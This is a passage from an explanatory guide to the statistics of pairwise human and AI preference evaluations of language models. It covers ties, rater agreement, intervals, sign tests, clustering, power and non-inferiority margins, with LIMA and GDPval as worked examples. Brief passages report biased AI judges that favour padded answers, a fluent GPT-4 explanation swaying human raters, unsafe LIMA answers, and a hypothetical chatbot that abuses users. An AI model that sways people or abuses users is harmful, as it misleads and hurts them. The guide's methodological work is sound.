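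The researchers argue that the readers had different tastes and weren't careless, but some of their evidence is weak. They mention three pairs on which all seven readers agreed, but seven people choosing by coin toss would all agree on about one pair in 60. They also note that readers' overall choices matched their ratings on specific qualities such as empathy, but someone who picked a favourite at random and then rated it higher on every quality would look just as consistent.

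Differences between individual readers are better evidence. One reader preferred the newer, reasoning-trained model in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%. A reader choosing at random would very rarely show an 80% preference over 60 pairs.

If the researchers are right, the overall preference of 55.2% for the reasoning models is an average over people who wanted different things, not evidence that readers found the stories about equally good, and seven other readers could easily have given a different result. Solving this problem would take more readers rather than more pairs. Reporting each reader's preference rate separately would also help. Readers had no tie option, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the preferences may have been indifference.

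### The margin of error on agreement

Agreement is itself an estimate from a sample. If n pairs of verdicts have an average agreement of p, the 95% margin of error is at most about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The 82% agreement on LIMA's 50 examples has a margin of ±11 points, or a range from 71% to 93%, assuming one pair of verdicts per example. The margin would be about ±7 points if every disagreement involved a tie, because half-point scores vary less. The chance-corrected figure of 0.62 has a margin of up to ±0.23.

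The gap between the crowd workers' 82% agreement and the authors' 78% is two points of score over 50 examples. It would have closed if two pairs of opposite verdicts from the authors had matched. We therefore can't tell whether crowd workers agreed with each other more than authors did, or whether members of either group agreed more with each other than with GPT-4.

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GPT-4 is on a par with human annotators and essentially passes the "Turking Test", a test of whether a model can do a crowd worker's job. The similar scores are compatible with that claim, but also with GPT-4 being ten points worse. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* had much more data, with three experts judging each of 5,651 pairs. It reports 71.4% raw agreement and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428 (95% interval 0.412 to 0.444).

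An interval also depends on what the researchers treat as random. OpenAI calculated its intervals for GDPval by repeatedly resampling the grades for each piece of work and averaging over all the work. This captures variation between grades but not variation from the choice of tasks, so the intervals are probably too narrow for a claim about professional work in general.

The choice of raters adds uncertainty too. In *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, Gwet works through an example with four raters and 12 items. The lower end of the interval for alpha is 0.42 if the conclusion applies only to those four raters, and 0.31 if they represent a larger population. Claims about crowd workers or professionals in general need the wider interval.

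### Agreement and correctness

Raters who agree can all be wrong in the same way. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and padded each one by repeating its list in different words. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, so they made the same mistake in at least 19. They therefore agreed at least about 83% of the time, more than any of LIMA's agreement figures.

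A judge's agreement with itself is no better evidence that its verdicts are correct. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 almost always repeated its own verdicts, but in one of Zheng's tests it accepted wrong answers to maths problems in 14 of 20 trials. When the researchers supplied a reference solution, it failed in three.

Adding more AI judges helps less if they share the same biases. In the study of short stories, the judging system preferred the reasoning model in 98.3% of pairs, and all five versions of the judge strongly favored it. An evaluator who looked only at agreement between the judges would have trusted them far more than the human readers. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, pooled the votes of eight AI judges, but the panel predicted people's preferences less well than a single small model trained on human verdicts.

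People share biases, so they may all prefer a longer or more confident answer that contains an error. When a question has a checkable answer, evaluators should compare some of the raters' verdicts with it. Questions of taste may have no correct answer, and agreement then mainly shows how far similar people would share the group's preference.

Zheng and colleagues also showed GPT-4's reasoning to people who disagreed with its verdict. These people called the reasoning reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. They may have noticed something they had missed, or deferred to a fluent explanation. Either way, evaluators should collect independent verdicts before any discussion and calculate agreement from those.

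### What to report

An evaluator who publishes an "equivalent or preferred" rate should publish the following alongside it:

- The number of raters per comparison, how many comparisons had more than one rater, and how the evaluators selected the raters. If they removed people for disagreeing with others, they should also give the agreement before the removal.
- The full 3 × 3 table of labels, with one rater's wins, ties and losses in the rows and the other's in the columns. With more than two raters, the table can pool every pair of verdicts on the same comparison. Readers can calculate all the pairwise measures in this section from it.
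- Raw agreement and chance-corrected agreement, with the name of the coefficient and the credit it gives for a tie against a win or a loss. If one label accounts for nearly all verdicts, both weighted kappa and AC2 are worth reporting.
- Agreement on ties alone, meaning how often a second rater also declares a tie when the first one does, next to the overall tie share. For MT-Bench's opening questions, these were about 43% and 21%.
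- A 95% interval for each agreement figure, and whether it allows for a different choice of raters as well as different prompts.

Rater agreement should be measured on the same pair of models as the main result. LIMA's agreement figures come from 50 examples with randomly chosen pairs of models, so they don't show how well raters agreed when comparing LIMA with GPT-4.

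## Putting intervals and tests on the result

The LIMA study used 300 prompts. Another 300 of the same kind would have given somewhat different percentages, and a confidence interval estimates how different. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. It accounts for chance in which prompts were sampled, but not for bias in how they were chosen. Zhou and colleagues wrote most of the test prompts themselves, so intervals for LIMA apply to prompts the same people might have written, not to everything users ask.

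LIMA doesn't report the number of raters per prompt, so the calculations for it here assume one, except those specifically about several ratings per prompt.

### An interval for one share

For a share p of n independent comparisons, the approximate 95% interval uses the same margin as rater agreement did:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. For LIMA's tie-inclusive rate of 43% against GPT-4, the standard error is √(0.43 × 0.57/300), or 2.9 points. The margin is 5.6 points, so the interval runs from 37.4% to 48.6%. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

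Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this approach for language model tests in general and suggests printing the standard error in brackets after each score. For a score reported as "43% (2.9%)", the margin of error is roughly twice the number in brackets.

The formula fails when the sample is small or the share is close to 0% or 100%. If a model loses none of 30 safety comparisons, its tie-inclusive rate is 100% and the formula gives a margin of zero, even though 30 comparisons are too few to rule out losses in general. If the model loses one of the 30, the interval runs from 90.2% to an impossible 103.1%.

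Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids both problems. It contains every true share that is reasonably compatible with the result. With z = 1.96, its ends are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

This gives 88.6% to 100% for no losses in 30, and 83.3% to 99.4% for one loss. So the model with no losses might still lose one safety comparison in nine.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated results with known true values. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the simple formula for large samples.) With 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's intervals did much better, as did Bayesian intervals, which start from a neutral assumption about the true share and update it with the data.

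Miller's advice and this warning conflict less than they seem to, because Bowyer and colleagues accept the simple formula for tests with thousands of questions, and for LIMA's 43% it differs from Wilson's interval by only about a tenth of a percentage point. But Wilson's interval is just as easy to compute with standard software, so there is little reason not to use it for a single share.

### An interval for the lead

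Evaluators who want to know which model is better need an interval for the net preference, w − l, because an interval for the tie-inclusive rate doesn't show this.

Score each comparison +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The average score is w − l. The average squared score is w + l, because wins and losses both square to 1. The variance of a single score is the average square minus the square of the average, so the variance of the net preference over n comparisons is

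[w + l − (w − l)²]/n.

Against GPT-4, LIMA's net preference is 18 − 57 = −39 points. The variance is (0.75 − 0.1521)/300, or about 0.0020, so the standard error is about 4.5 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8.7 points and an interval from roughly −48 to −30. The whole interval is far below zero, which is strong evidence that raters preferred GPT-4.

The half-credit score is 50% plus half the net preference, so its margin is also half as large. LIMA scored 30.5% ± 4.4 points.

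For a small study, Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method extends easily to three outcomes. The extended version adds one to each of the counts of wins, ties and losses and uses the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of shares that sum to 1). It then draws a few thousand sets of shares and calculates w − l for each. The middle 95% of these values is the interval. The share of draws with w above l estimates the probability that the tested model is better, which is what most readers want to know.

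### Why 50% is the wrong test

A statistical test measures how surprising the data would be if a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference, were true. When there are ties, a tie-inclusive rate of 50% does not mean "no difference", so testing the rate against 50% does not test that hypothesis.

Testing an "equivalent or preferred" rate against 50% can give a significant result for both chatbots. LIMA's rate against Bard was 58%, and Bard's rate from the same verdicts was 67%. If the true rate were 50%, the standard error would be √(0.25/300), or 2.9 points, so LIMA's rate is 2.8 standard errors above 50% and Bard's is 5.9. LIMA's developer could truthfully announce that LIMA was at least as good as Bard significantly more than half the time, even though Bard won more often.

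Suppose two models are equally good and raters call 25% of comparisons ties. Each model's true rate is then 62.5%, the parity line. With 300 prompts, a test against 50% would be significant for a given model about 99% of the time.

Testing against the parity line solves this problem, but evaluators should not use the margin for the tie-inclusive rate, because the parity line depends on the tie share, which is estimated from the same comparisons. The distance from the line is (w − l)/2, so its margin is half that of the net preference. LIMA finished 4.5 points below parity with Bard, with a margin of 4.9 points.

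### The sign test

The simplest correct test uses only the decisive comparisons. Let W and L be the numbers of wins and losses. If raters are equally likely to prefer either model, each decisive comparison is like a coin toss. The expected number of wins is (W + L)/2, with a standard deviation of √(W + L)/2. The distance between the actual and expected wins, in standard deviations, is

z = (W − L)/√(W + L).

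A z beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level, meaning equally good models would produce a lead that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues published percentages, which convert to these approximate counts:

| Baseline | LIMA wins | LIMA losses | z | Net preference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 159 | 78 | 5.3 | +27 (+17 to +37) |
| DaVinci003 | 132 | 105 | 1.75 | +9 (−1 to +19) |
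| Bard | 99 | 126 | −1.8 | −9 (−19 to +1) |
| Claude | 72 | 162 | −5.9 | −30 (−39 to −21) |
| GPT-4 | 54 | 171 | −7.8 | −39 (−48 to −30) |

Sampling error is very unlikely to explain three of the five results. They would remain statistically significant even after correcting for the five comparisons.

The other two comparisons are not significant at the 5% level. Zhou and colleagues write that LIMA "outperforms" DaVinci003, but equally good models would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. For Bard's lead over LIMA, the figure is about 7%. Rounding in the published percentages can't make either gap significant. The counts most favourable to LIMA against DaVinci003, 133 wins and 104 losses, give a z of 1.88, and those most favourable to Bard give 1.93, both below the required 1.96.

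The result would pass a one-sided test, because a lead this large in LIMA's favour would occur about 4% of the time if the two models were equally good. But that test is justified only if the researchers cared solely about whether LIMA was better than DaVinci003 and chose that direction before seeing the data. The paper doesn't describe any test for the preference study.

The 5% level is only a convention, and reporting only "not significant" loses information. The Bayesian method gives a probability of about 96% that LIMA really was better than DaVinci003 on prompts like these, and about the same probability that Bard was better than LIMA, so "probably better" would have been a fair description of both results.

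The sign test ignores ties because two equal models can tie often or rarely, but ties still belong in the reported result. If a model wins 30 comparisons, loses 90 and ties 2,880, z is −5.5, so the deficit is almost certainly real. But the net preference is only −2 points, a difference most users would never notice.

With few decisive comparisons, evaluators should use the exact binomial test, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly. For 3 wins and 9 losses, z is −1.73, which suggests that equal models would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time, but the exact test gives 15%.

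### Several ratings of one prompt

All these formulas assume that the comparisons are independent, but ratings of the same prompt usually aren't. If a prompt suits one model, every rater who sees it is more likely to prefer that model, so a second rating of the same prompt adds less information than a rating of a new one. Statisticians call such groups of related observations clusters.

If each prompt has m ratings and any two ratings of the same prompt have a correlation of ρ (rho), then n ratings carry about as much information as

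n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0, every rating counts in full. With ρ = 1, the extra ratings are copies and only the number of prompts matters.

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues collected 1,980 comparisons per model, nine on each of 220 tasks (three attempts with three graders each). All nine use the same professional's work as the baseline, so if that work is poor, the model benefits in all nine. They don't report the correlation within tasks. If it were 0.5, the divisor would be 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5, and the 1,980 comparisons would provide only as much information as 396 independent ones. For a rate near 50%, the margin would grow from ±2.2 points to ±4.9.

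The choice of margin could change a conclusion. Claude Opus 4.1 had a tie-inclusive rate of 47.6%. Suppose there were no ties, so that 50% was the parity line. With the narrow margin, the upper end of the interval is 49.8%, and the model is significantly worse than the professionals. With the wider margin, the upper end is 52.5%, and the difference is not significant.

Stronger results remain distinguishable from zero. GPT-5.2 Thinking had a net preference of +20.7 points. If OpenAI used the same design for it, the margin would be ±8.5 points with a correlation of 0.5, and ±11.4 points even if the nine ratings of each task were identical. Sampling error therefore does not explain the model's lead over the professionals on these tasks.

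Results for single occupations are much weaker. Patwardhan and colleagues chart win rates for all 44 occupations, but the public set has only five tasks for each. With a correlation of 0.5, the 45 comparisons for each occupation carry about as much information as nine independent ones, which gives a margin of roughly ±33 points. The charts can suggest where to look next, but they are very weak evidence of whether a model is better at one profession than another.

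The correction can also be large in ordinary question-and-answer tests. Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering for three tests, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was about three times the unclustered one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

Clustering is not always a problem. Correcting for it made practically no difference on Chatbot Arena, where users write their own prompts. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports that almost no prompt there occurred twice for the same pair of models.

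#### What clustering could mean for LIMA

Suppose three workers judged every pair in the LIMA study, and the published percentages pool all 900 votes. If votes on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 900 votes would be worth 450 independent ones. LIMA's z would rise from 1.75 to 2.15 against DaVinci003 and move from −1.8 to −2.2 against Bard. Both results would then be significant, but neither would be if the correlation were 0.8.

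Whether LIMA significantly outperformed DaVinci003 therefore depends on a number that the paper omits. One sentence about the raters would have settled it.

#### Resampling by prompt

Evaluators can get the interval right without knowing ρ. When every prompt has the same number of ratings, they can average the +1, 0 and −1 scores for each prompt and treat those averages as the data. GDPval then has 220 observations, and the ordinary standard error of their mean accounts for clustering.

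The bootstrap is more flexible. It works by resampling the data:

1. Draw 220 tasks at random from the 220, with replacement, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all.
2. Each time a task comes up, include all nine of its comparisons.
3. Calculate the net preference, or any other measure, for this artificial sample.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

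The second step matters most because drawing from the 1,980 comparisons individually would treat them as independent and give the narrow interval again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which tests models on several paraphrases of each question, resamples whole questions for this reason.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling or the measure is complicated. It is most useful when prompts have different numbers of ratings, or when the measure is a ratio such as the decisive-only win rate. It does not make up for a small sample. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, bootstrap intervals were too narrow, as were those from the simple formula, and the standard correction for clustering was also inadequate when there were few questions. No method can help much with only five tasks, as in a single GDPval occupation.

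#### More raters or more prompts

The same formula can help in choosing between grading more tasks and collecting more comparisons per task. With a correlation of 0.5, GDPval's nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks are equivalent to 396 independent comparisons. Three per task would have been equivalent to 330, with a third of the grading. More grading of the same 220 tasks could never raise the equivalent above 440, but doubling the number of tasks, with nine comparisons each, would raise it to 792.

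New tasks cost money too, and GDPval's came from experienced professionals. Measuring agreement also requires several ratings per prompt. But once each prompt has two or three, rating a new prompt is usually more useful than rating an existing one again.

The same applies to sampling several answers from a model. In Miller's example, question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

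### Comparing two models against the same baseline

A pairwise comparison already matches two answers to the same prompt. But people also compare the rates of two models that each faced the same baseline, as when GPT-5.2 Pro scores 74.1% on GDPval and GPT-5.2 Thinking 70.9%. The difference has its own margin, which is larger than either model's if the errors are unrelated:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

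If each model had the equivalent of 396 independent comparisons, the margin would be 6.2 points, so the 3.2-point gap could easily be due to chance.

When both models attempted the same tasks, Miller recommends calculating the difference on each task and then the standard error of those differences. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and taking the difference cancels out this shared difficulty. If the two models' task scores had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would shrink to 4.4 points, still more than the gap.

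Pro's lead of 10.2 points in clear wins is more secure, since even the cruder method gives it a margin of only 6.9 points.

*evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for paired and clustered calculations like these and describes every routine in it as "decades old". The lack of error bars in published evaluations therefore isn't due to a lack of methods.

### Intervals for AI judges

An AI judge adds an error that more prompts can't reduce. A different judge, or different instructions to the same one, could shift every verdict in the same direction. The ordinary interval still shrinks as prompts are added, so a very large study can have a narrow interval around the wrong rate.

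In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in tests on safety and political ideology, so the correct intervals would be two to three times as wide. On data from Chatbot Arena, ordinary 95% intervals captured the true value less often as the number of comparisons grew.

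In the safety test, three AI judges rated 141 responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and the wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost. Repeating every judgment eight times and adding more wordings would reduce the error only a little further.

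The wording of the instructions may matter more in pairwise comparisons, where strict instructions can produce many extra ties. An evaluator can check this with a small pilot in which a few judges each use the same few sets of instructions. Zhou and colleagues repeated their study with GPT-4 as the only judge, so an interval around the resulting 34% tie-inclusive rate for LIMA would describe GPT-4's verdicts on similar prompts, not those of AI judges in general.

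### How many comparisons are enough

Power is the chance that a study will detect a difference that really exists. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives a simple formula for planning. If δ (delta) is the distance of the true decisive-only win rate from 50%, the number of decisive comparisons needed for 90% power at the 5% level is

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 1.28 from the power. Halving the difference quadruples the number of comparisons.

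The formula counts only decisive comparisons, so evaluators must divide its result by 1 − t, where t is the tie rate, to get the total including ties. The table uses the study's median tie rates, 11.4% for well-sampled pairs on Chatbot Arena and 21.1% for close ones.

| Decisive-only win rate | Decisive comparisons needed | Total with 11.4% ties | Total with 21.1% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 6,600 | 7,400 | 8,300 |
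| 55% | 1,050 | 1,190 | 1,330 |
| 60% | 260 | 300 | 330 |
| 70% | 66 | 74 | 83 |

LIMA's decisive-only rate against GPT-4 was 24%, so about 50 prompts would have been enough to detect the difference. Its rate against Bard was 44%. If that was the true rate, the study needed about 730 decisive comparisons, or 970 prompts with 25% ties. With 300 prompts, it had only about a 44% chance of a significant result, and the chance was similar for the comparison with DaVinci003. The study could reliably detect only leads of about 16 points or more in net preference.

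Such close contests are common. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that 6 of 34 well-sampled pairs on Chatbot Arena had decisive-only win rates within 10 points of 50%, and the typical one needed about 500 decisive votes. Among pairs of models that wrote code, 41% were that close, even though raters could run the programs. Pairs that were within 10 points after 50 votes tended to remain too close to call after 200.

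Frequent ties also make rankings harder to establish. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) converted the graded outputs of several text classifiers to yes-or-no answers, after which 88% of comparisons were ties. They found that rankings with many ties took far more comparisons to settle.

#### Choosing the difference to look for

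*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive comparisons. In its example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, which implies a full study of about 731 comparisons. But the margin of error on that pilot is almost 14 points, so the true rate could be from 42% to 70%. The full study would need only 66 comparisons if the true rate were 70%, but more than 26,000 if it were 51%.

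A pilot can show that a difference is large but can't measure a small one, so it is safer to plan the number of comparisons around the smallest difference that would matter to a user or buyer. If nobody would switch models for less than a 60–40 split, 260 decisive comparisons are enough.

The choice of prompts also affects power. The same study found larger differences between models on MT-Bench's fixed questions than on Chatbot Arena, and preferences between the same two models varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench. Evaluators can therefore save money by choosing prompts carefully, but the result then applies only to those kinds of prompts, and a model's lead may be much smaller in everyday use.

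#### Inconclusive results

A study may find no significant difference because it was too small, and the interval shows whether it was. The interval for LIMA's net preference against Bard runs from about −19 to +1, so the data are compatible with near-equality and also with a substantial lead for Bard. It would be wrong to call the two models equivalent on this evidence. That claim needs an interval narrow enough to rule out every difference that matters, which is what a non-inferiority or equivalence test checks.

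### A model results line

A single line can hold everything a reader needs to repeat these calculations. It should give the three shares, the number of prompts, the number of ratings per prompt, and the net preference with its interval. If there are several ratings per prompt, it should also say that the interval allows for clustering. For the result that Zhou and colleagues described as LIMA outperforming DaVinci003, it would read:

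LIMA won 44% of its comparisons against DaVinci003 (w), tied 21% (t) and lost 35% (l). Its net preference is +9 points, with a 95% interval of −1 to +19, assuming one rating for each of the 300 prompts.

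## Deciding what the result shows against a stronger baseline

A model that loses to the best available chatbot may still be worth announcing. In May 2023, it was news that a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples could sometimes beat GPT-4. But "equivalent or preferred in 43% of cases" can be read as at least four different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the tie-inclusive rate alone shows |
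|---|---|---|
| The tested model sometimes wins | The strict win rate, and a check that careless raters didn't produce the wins | Nothing, since 43% is compatible with no wins at all |
| Raters often see no large difference | The tie share, the wording of the tie option, and control pairs | Only that ties can't exceed the rate |
| The tested model is no worse than the baseline by more than a stated margin | A margin fixed before the study, and an interval for the net preference | Enough only if the loss rate is smaller than the margin |
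| The tested model is as good or better | An interval for the net preference that lies above zero | Enough to refute the claim if the rate is below 50%, but rarely enough to establish it |

LIMA did sometimes beat GPT-4, winning 18% of the comparisons. Careless raters can't explain that figure. Workers choosing at random among the three options would have had to give 54% of all verdicts to produce it, and people who guessed that often would not have reached 82% agreement. Raters also often saw no large difference, choosing "neither is significantly better" in a quarter of the comparisons.

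The other two claims depend on the net preference, which a headline rate limits but doesn't determine. If the tie-inclusive rate is R, the losses are 1 − R and the wins lie somewhere between 0 and R, so

R − 1 ≤ w − l ≤ 2R − 1.

Against GPT-4, LIMA's win rate minus its loss rate must lie between −57 and −14 points. The 95% interval around its 43% "equivalent or preferred" rate ends at 48.6%, still below 50%, so that rate alone rules out "as good or better" even after allowing for sampling error. Against Bard the limits are −42 and +16, so LIMA could have been better or worse. For GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval the limits are −15.1 and +69.8. Before allowing for sampling error, the model could therefore have trailed the professionals by at most about 15 points, whatever the share of ties.

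### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

An ordinary significance test assumes that two models are equal and looks for evidence that they differ. A small study seldom finds any, so a developer could make almost any model look "as good as" GPT-4 by testing it on very few prompts. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines this problem in compressed models that developers advertise as "near-lossless", and committed in advance not to treat a failure to find a difference as evidence of equivalence.

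A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Evaluators first choose a margin M, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the tested model is worse by at least that much:

w − l ≤ −M.

Evaluators reject the hypothesis that w − l ≤ −M if the 95% interval for w − l lies entirely above −M. This is a one-sided test at the 2.5% level.

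An equivalence test also has to rule out a large difference in the other direction. The usual method is two one-sided tests, often at the 5% level each, which gives the same result as checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between −M and +M. A developer needs an equivalence test to claim "as good as", but only a non-inferiority test to claim "not meaningfully worse than".

Zhou and colleagues set no margin, but we can apply one of 10 points of net preference to see how their results would have come out. The intervals again assume one rating per prompt.

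| Baseline | LIMA's net preference, with 95% interval | Result with a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | +27 (+17 to +37) | Better |
| DaVinci003 | +9 (−1 to +19) | Not worse by more than the margin, but not shown to be better |
| Bard | −9 (−19 to +1) | Undecided |
| Claude | −30 (−39 to −21) | Worse by more than the margin |
| GPT-4 | −39 (−48 to −30) | Worse by more than the margin |

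The interval against Bard includes zero but also extends well below −10, so the study shows neither that LIMA was worse nor that it was about as good. The 58% in the abstract makes the result look more conclusive than it is.

#### How many prompts a non-inferiority claim takes

If two models are truly equal, the number of independent prompts needed for a 90% chance of passing is about

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² × (w + l) / M².

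With 25% ties, w + l is 0.75, so testing against a 10-point margin takes about 790 prompts if the models are equal. With LIMA's 300 prompts, equal models would pass only about half the time. A tested model that is really 5 points worse is still within the margin, but showing this takes about 3,100 prompts because the model is half as far from the margin's limit.

An equivalence test with the same margin, at the usual 5% level on each side, takes about 810 prompts when the models are equal.

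#### Choosing the margin

Ten points is a lenient margin. With 25% ties, a model exactly at the margin would win 32.5% of comparisons and lose 42.5%, almost the same as LIMA's result against Bard. Many buyers would call that model worse. A 5-point margin is easier to defend, but it takes four times as many prompts.

*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) compares its own 2-point margin with those of three large medical trials, which allowed differences of 3.5, 8 and 12 percentage points in the share of patients with a given outcome. The 3.5-point margin was for recurrent blood clots or death, and the 12-point margin was for viral suppression in HIV treatment. These margins can't be applied to chatbots, because a percentage point of patients and a point of net preference measure different things.

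A developer should also explain how it chose the shortfall it allows, so that readers can see where the figure came from even if they disagree with it. *CrownGen* (2025) tested whether dental crowns designed with AI assistance were at least as good as crowns from a fully manual process. Before the analysis, it set the allowed shortfall at 0.10 points on a reader score from 1 to 3, or 5% of the scale. The paper explains that this was meant to be stricter than the 10 to 15% that dental trials commonly allow.

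Evaluators who didn't set a margin in advance can still report the smallest deficit that their data rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" and doesn't present them as proof of equivalence, because anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin that passes. For LIMA against Bard, the data rule out deficits of more than about 19 points.

#### Careless raters make the test easier to pass

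Random verdicts shrink the measured difference between two models, which makes it easier to show that a model is no worse than its baseline and harder to show that it is better. If a fifth of verdicts are random, a true deficit of 12 points will be measured as 9.6 on average. With a large enough sample, researchers could then wrongly conclude that the model is non-inferior at a 10-point margin, and the narrow interval would make that conclusion look convincing. A non-inferiority claim therefore needs control pairs with an obvious winner, to show that the raters would have noticed a real difference.

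### What recent AI studies did with their margins

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model that adjusts sound through conversation. The researchers set an equivalence margin of 0.25 points on a five-point rating scale. The average difference was 0.115 points, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229, so the models met the test for equivalence.

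The whole interval lies above zero, so there is also some evidence of a real difference between the models, though a difference can be real and still too small to matter. At the stricter level common in non-inferiority trials, a 95% interval would end at about 0.250, right at the margin, so the claim would barely pass or barely fail.

Whether a chatbot passes a non-inferiority test can also depend on the answer format, so a fair test needs both sides to answer in the same format. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared ChatGPT with two intensive care specialists at predicting a dangerous loss of blood flow after a brain bleed. ChatGPT met the preset non-inferiority criterion in all three phases of the illness, but it gave exact probabilities while the specialists chose among four categories. When the researchers reduced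 ChatGPT's answers to the same four categories, they could no longer show non-inferiority in the first phase.

Rare outcomes require very large samples. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a trial of 105,934 women that counted interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with the standard reading by two radiologists, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI support was therefore non-inferior, but the trial did not show that it was better, and the data are compatible with up to 18% more interval cancers with AI support.

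The difference between "no worse" and "better" also appears in ordinary preference data. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, physicians blindly compared an AI model's one-line patient summaries with those written by other physicians. They preferred the model's in 50 of 99 cases and the physician's in 38, with 11 ties.

The model's tie-inclusive rate is 61.6%, about 6 points above the parity line. If we treat the cases as independent, its net preference is +12 points, with an interval from about −6 to +31. The data would meet a 10-point non-inferiority margin if the researchers had set one, but they don't show that the model was better.

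The same physicians also scored the summaries for accuracy, completeness and clinical utility, and the model's summaries scored clearly higher. The gap in accuracy was 0.78 points, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.06. The scores probably gave a clearer result than the pairwise choices because they record how much better one summary is, not just which one is better. When a study has few cases, evaluators may learn more from adding a short rating scale than from the pairwise choice.

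### When a tie is good enough

The tie-inclusive rate is most defensible when a user is deciding whether a cheaper model will do and mostly wants to know how often its work will be worse. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* formalises this idea as an "efficiency gain", in which a method's results are non-inferior and it uses clearly less of some resource. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends non-inferiority tests when a new model is cheaper, simpler or easier to interpret.

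Even so, the loss rate is only part of the decision. Let S be the saving per task, G the average benefit when the cheaper option does better, and D the average damage when it does worse. The expected gain per task from switching is

S + w × G − l × D.

The tie-inclusive rate supplies l and nothing else.

OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.2 Thinking did GDPval tasks at under 1% of the cost of professionals. Suppose a firm pays a professional $400 for a report and could get one from the model for $4. If the model's report is worse 29.1% of the time, and we count no benefit when it is better, switching saves money as long as the worse reports do less than about $1,360 of damage each on average. The damage may be below that for a sales presentation but above it for a legal brief. Having someone check the work also reduces the saving.

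*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) combines cost and accuracy differently, by calculating the expected cost of one correct solution. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per correct solution. This measure treats a failure only as wasted money, which is reasonable when the user can recognise a wrong answer and try again, but it greatly overrates a model whose mistakes go unnoticed.

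The severity of a chatbot's losses can matter more than their number. *MetaAI* describes a hypothetical chatbot that gives slightly better answers than its rival 90% of the time and abuses the user the other 10%. No company would want this chatbot, even though its tie-inclusive rate would be 90%.

LIMA had a milder version of this problem. Zhou and colleagues gave it 30 potentially sensitive prompts, and it responded safely to 80% of them, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. They didn't report the same check for the baselines, so readers can't tell whether LIMA's worst answers were worse than GPT-4's.

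The prompts must also resemble the user's own work. OpenAI describes GDPval's tasks as "well-specified", but many requests at work are vague or change halfway through. Mowshowitz quotes Adam Karvonen, who thought Claude Opus was "completely awful" at the manufacturing tasks he provided, although GDPval put it near parity in that field. One person's impression doesn't disprove the benchmark's result, but it is a good reason for a buyer to run a small trial on real tasks before relying on a loss rate somebody else measured.

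### What crowd workers missed in imitation models

A user choosing a cheaper model also has to trust that the raters noticed when its answers were worse. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), published the same month as LIMA, showed that this trust can be badly misplaced.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, taken mainly from conversations users had posted online. Several groups had already used this cheap method and claimed their models nearly matched ChatGPT.

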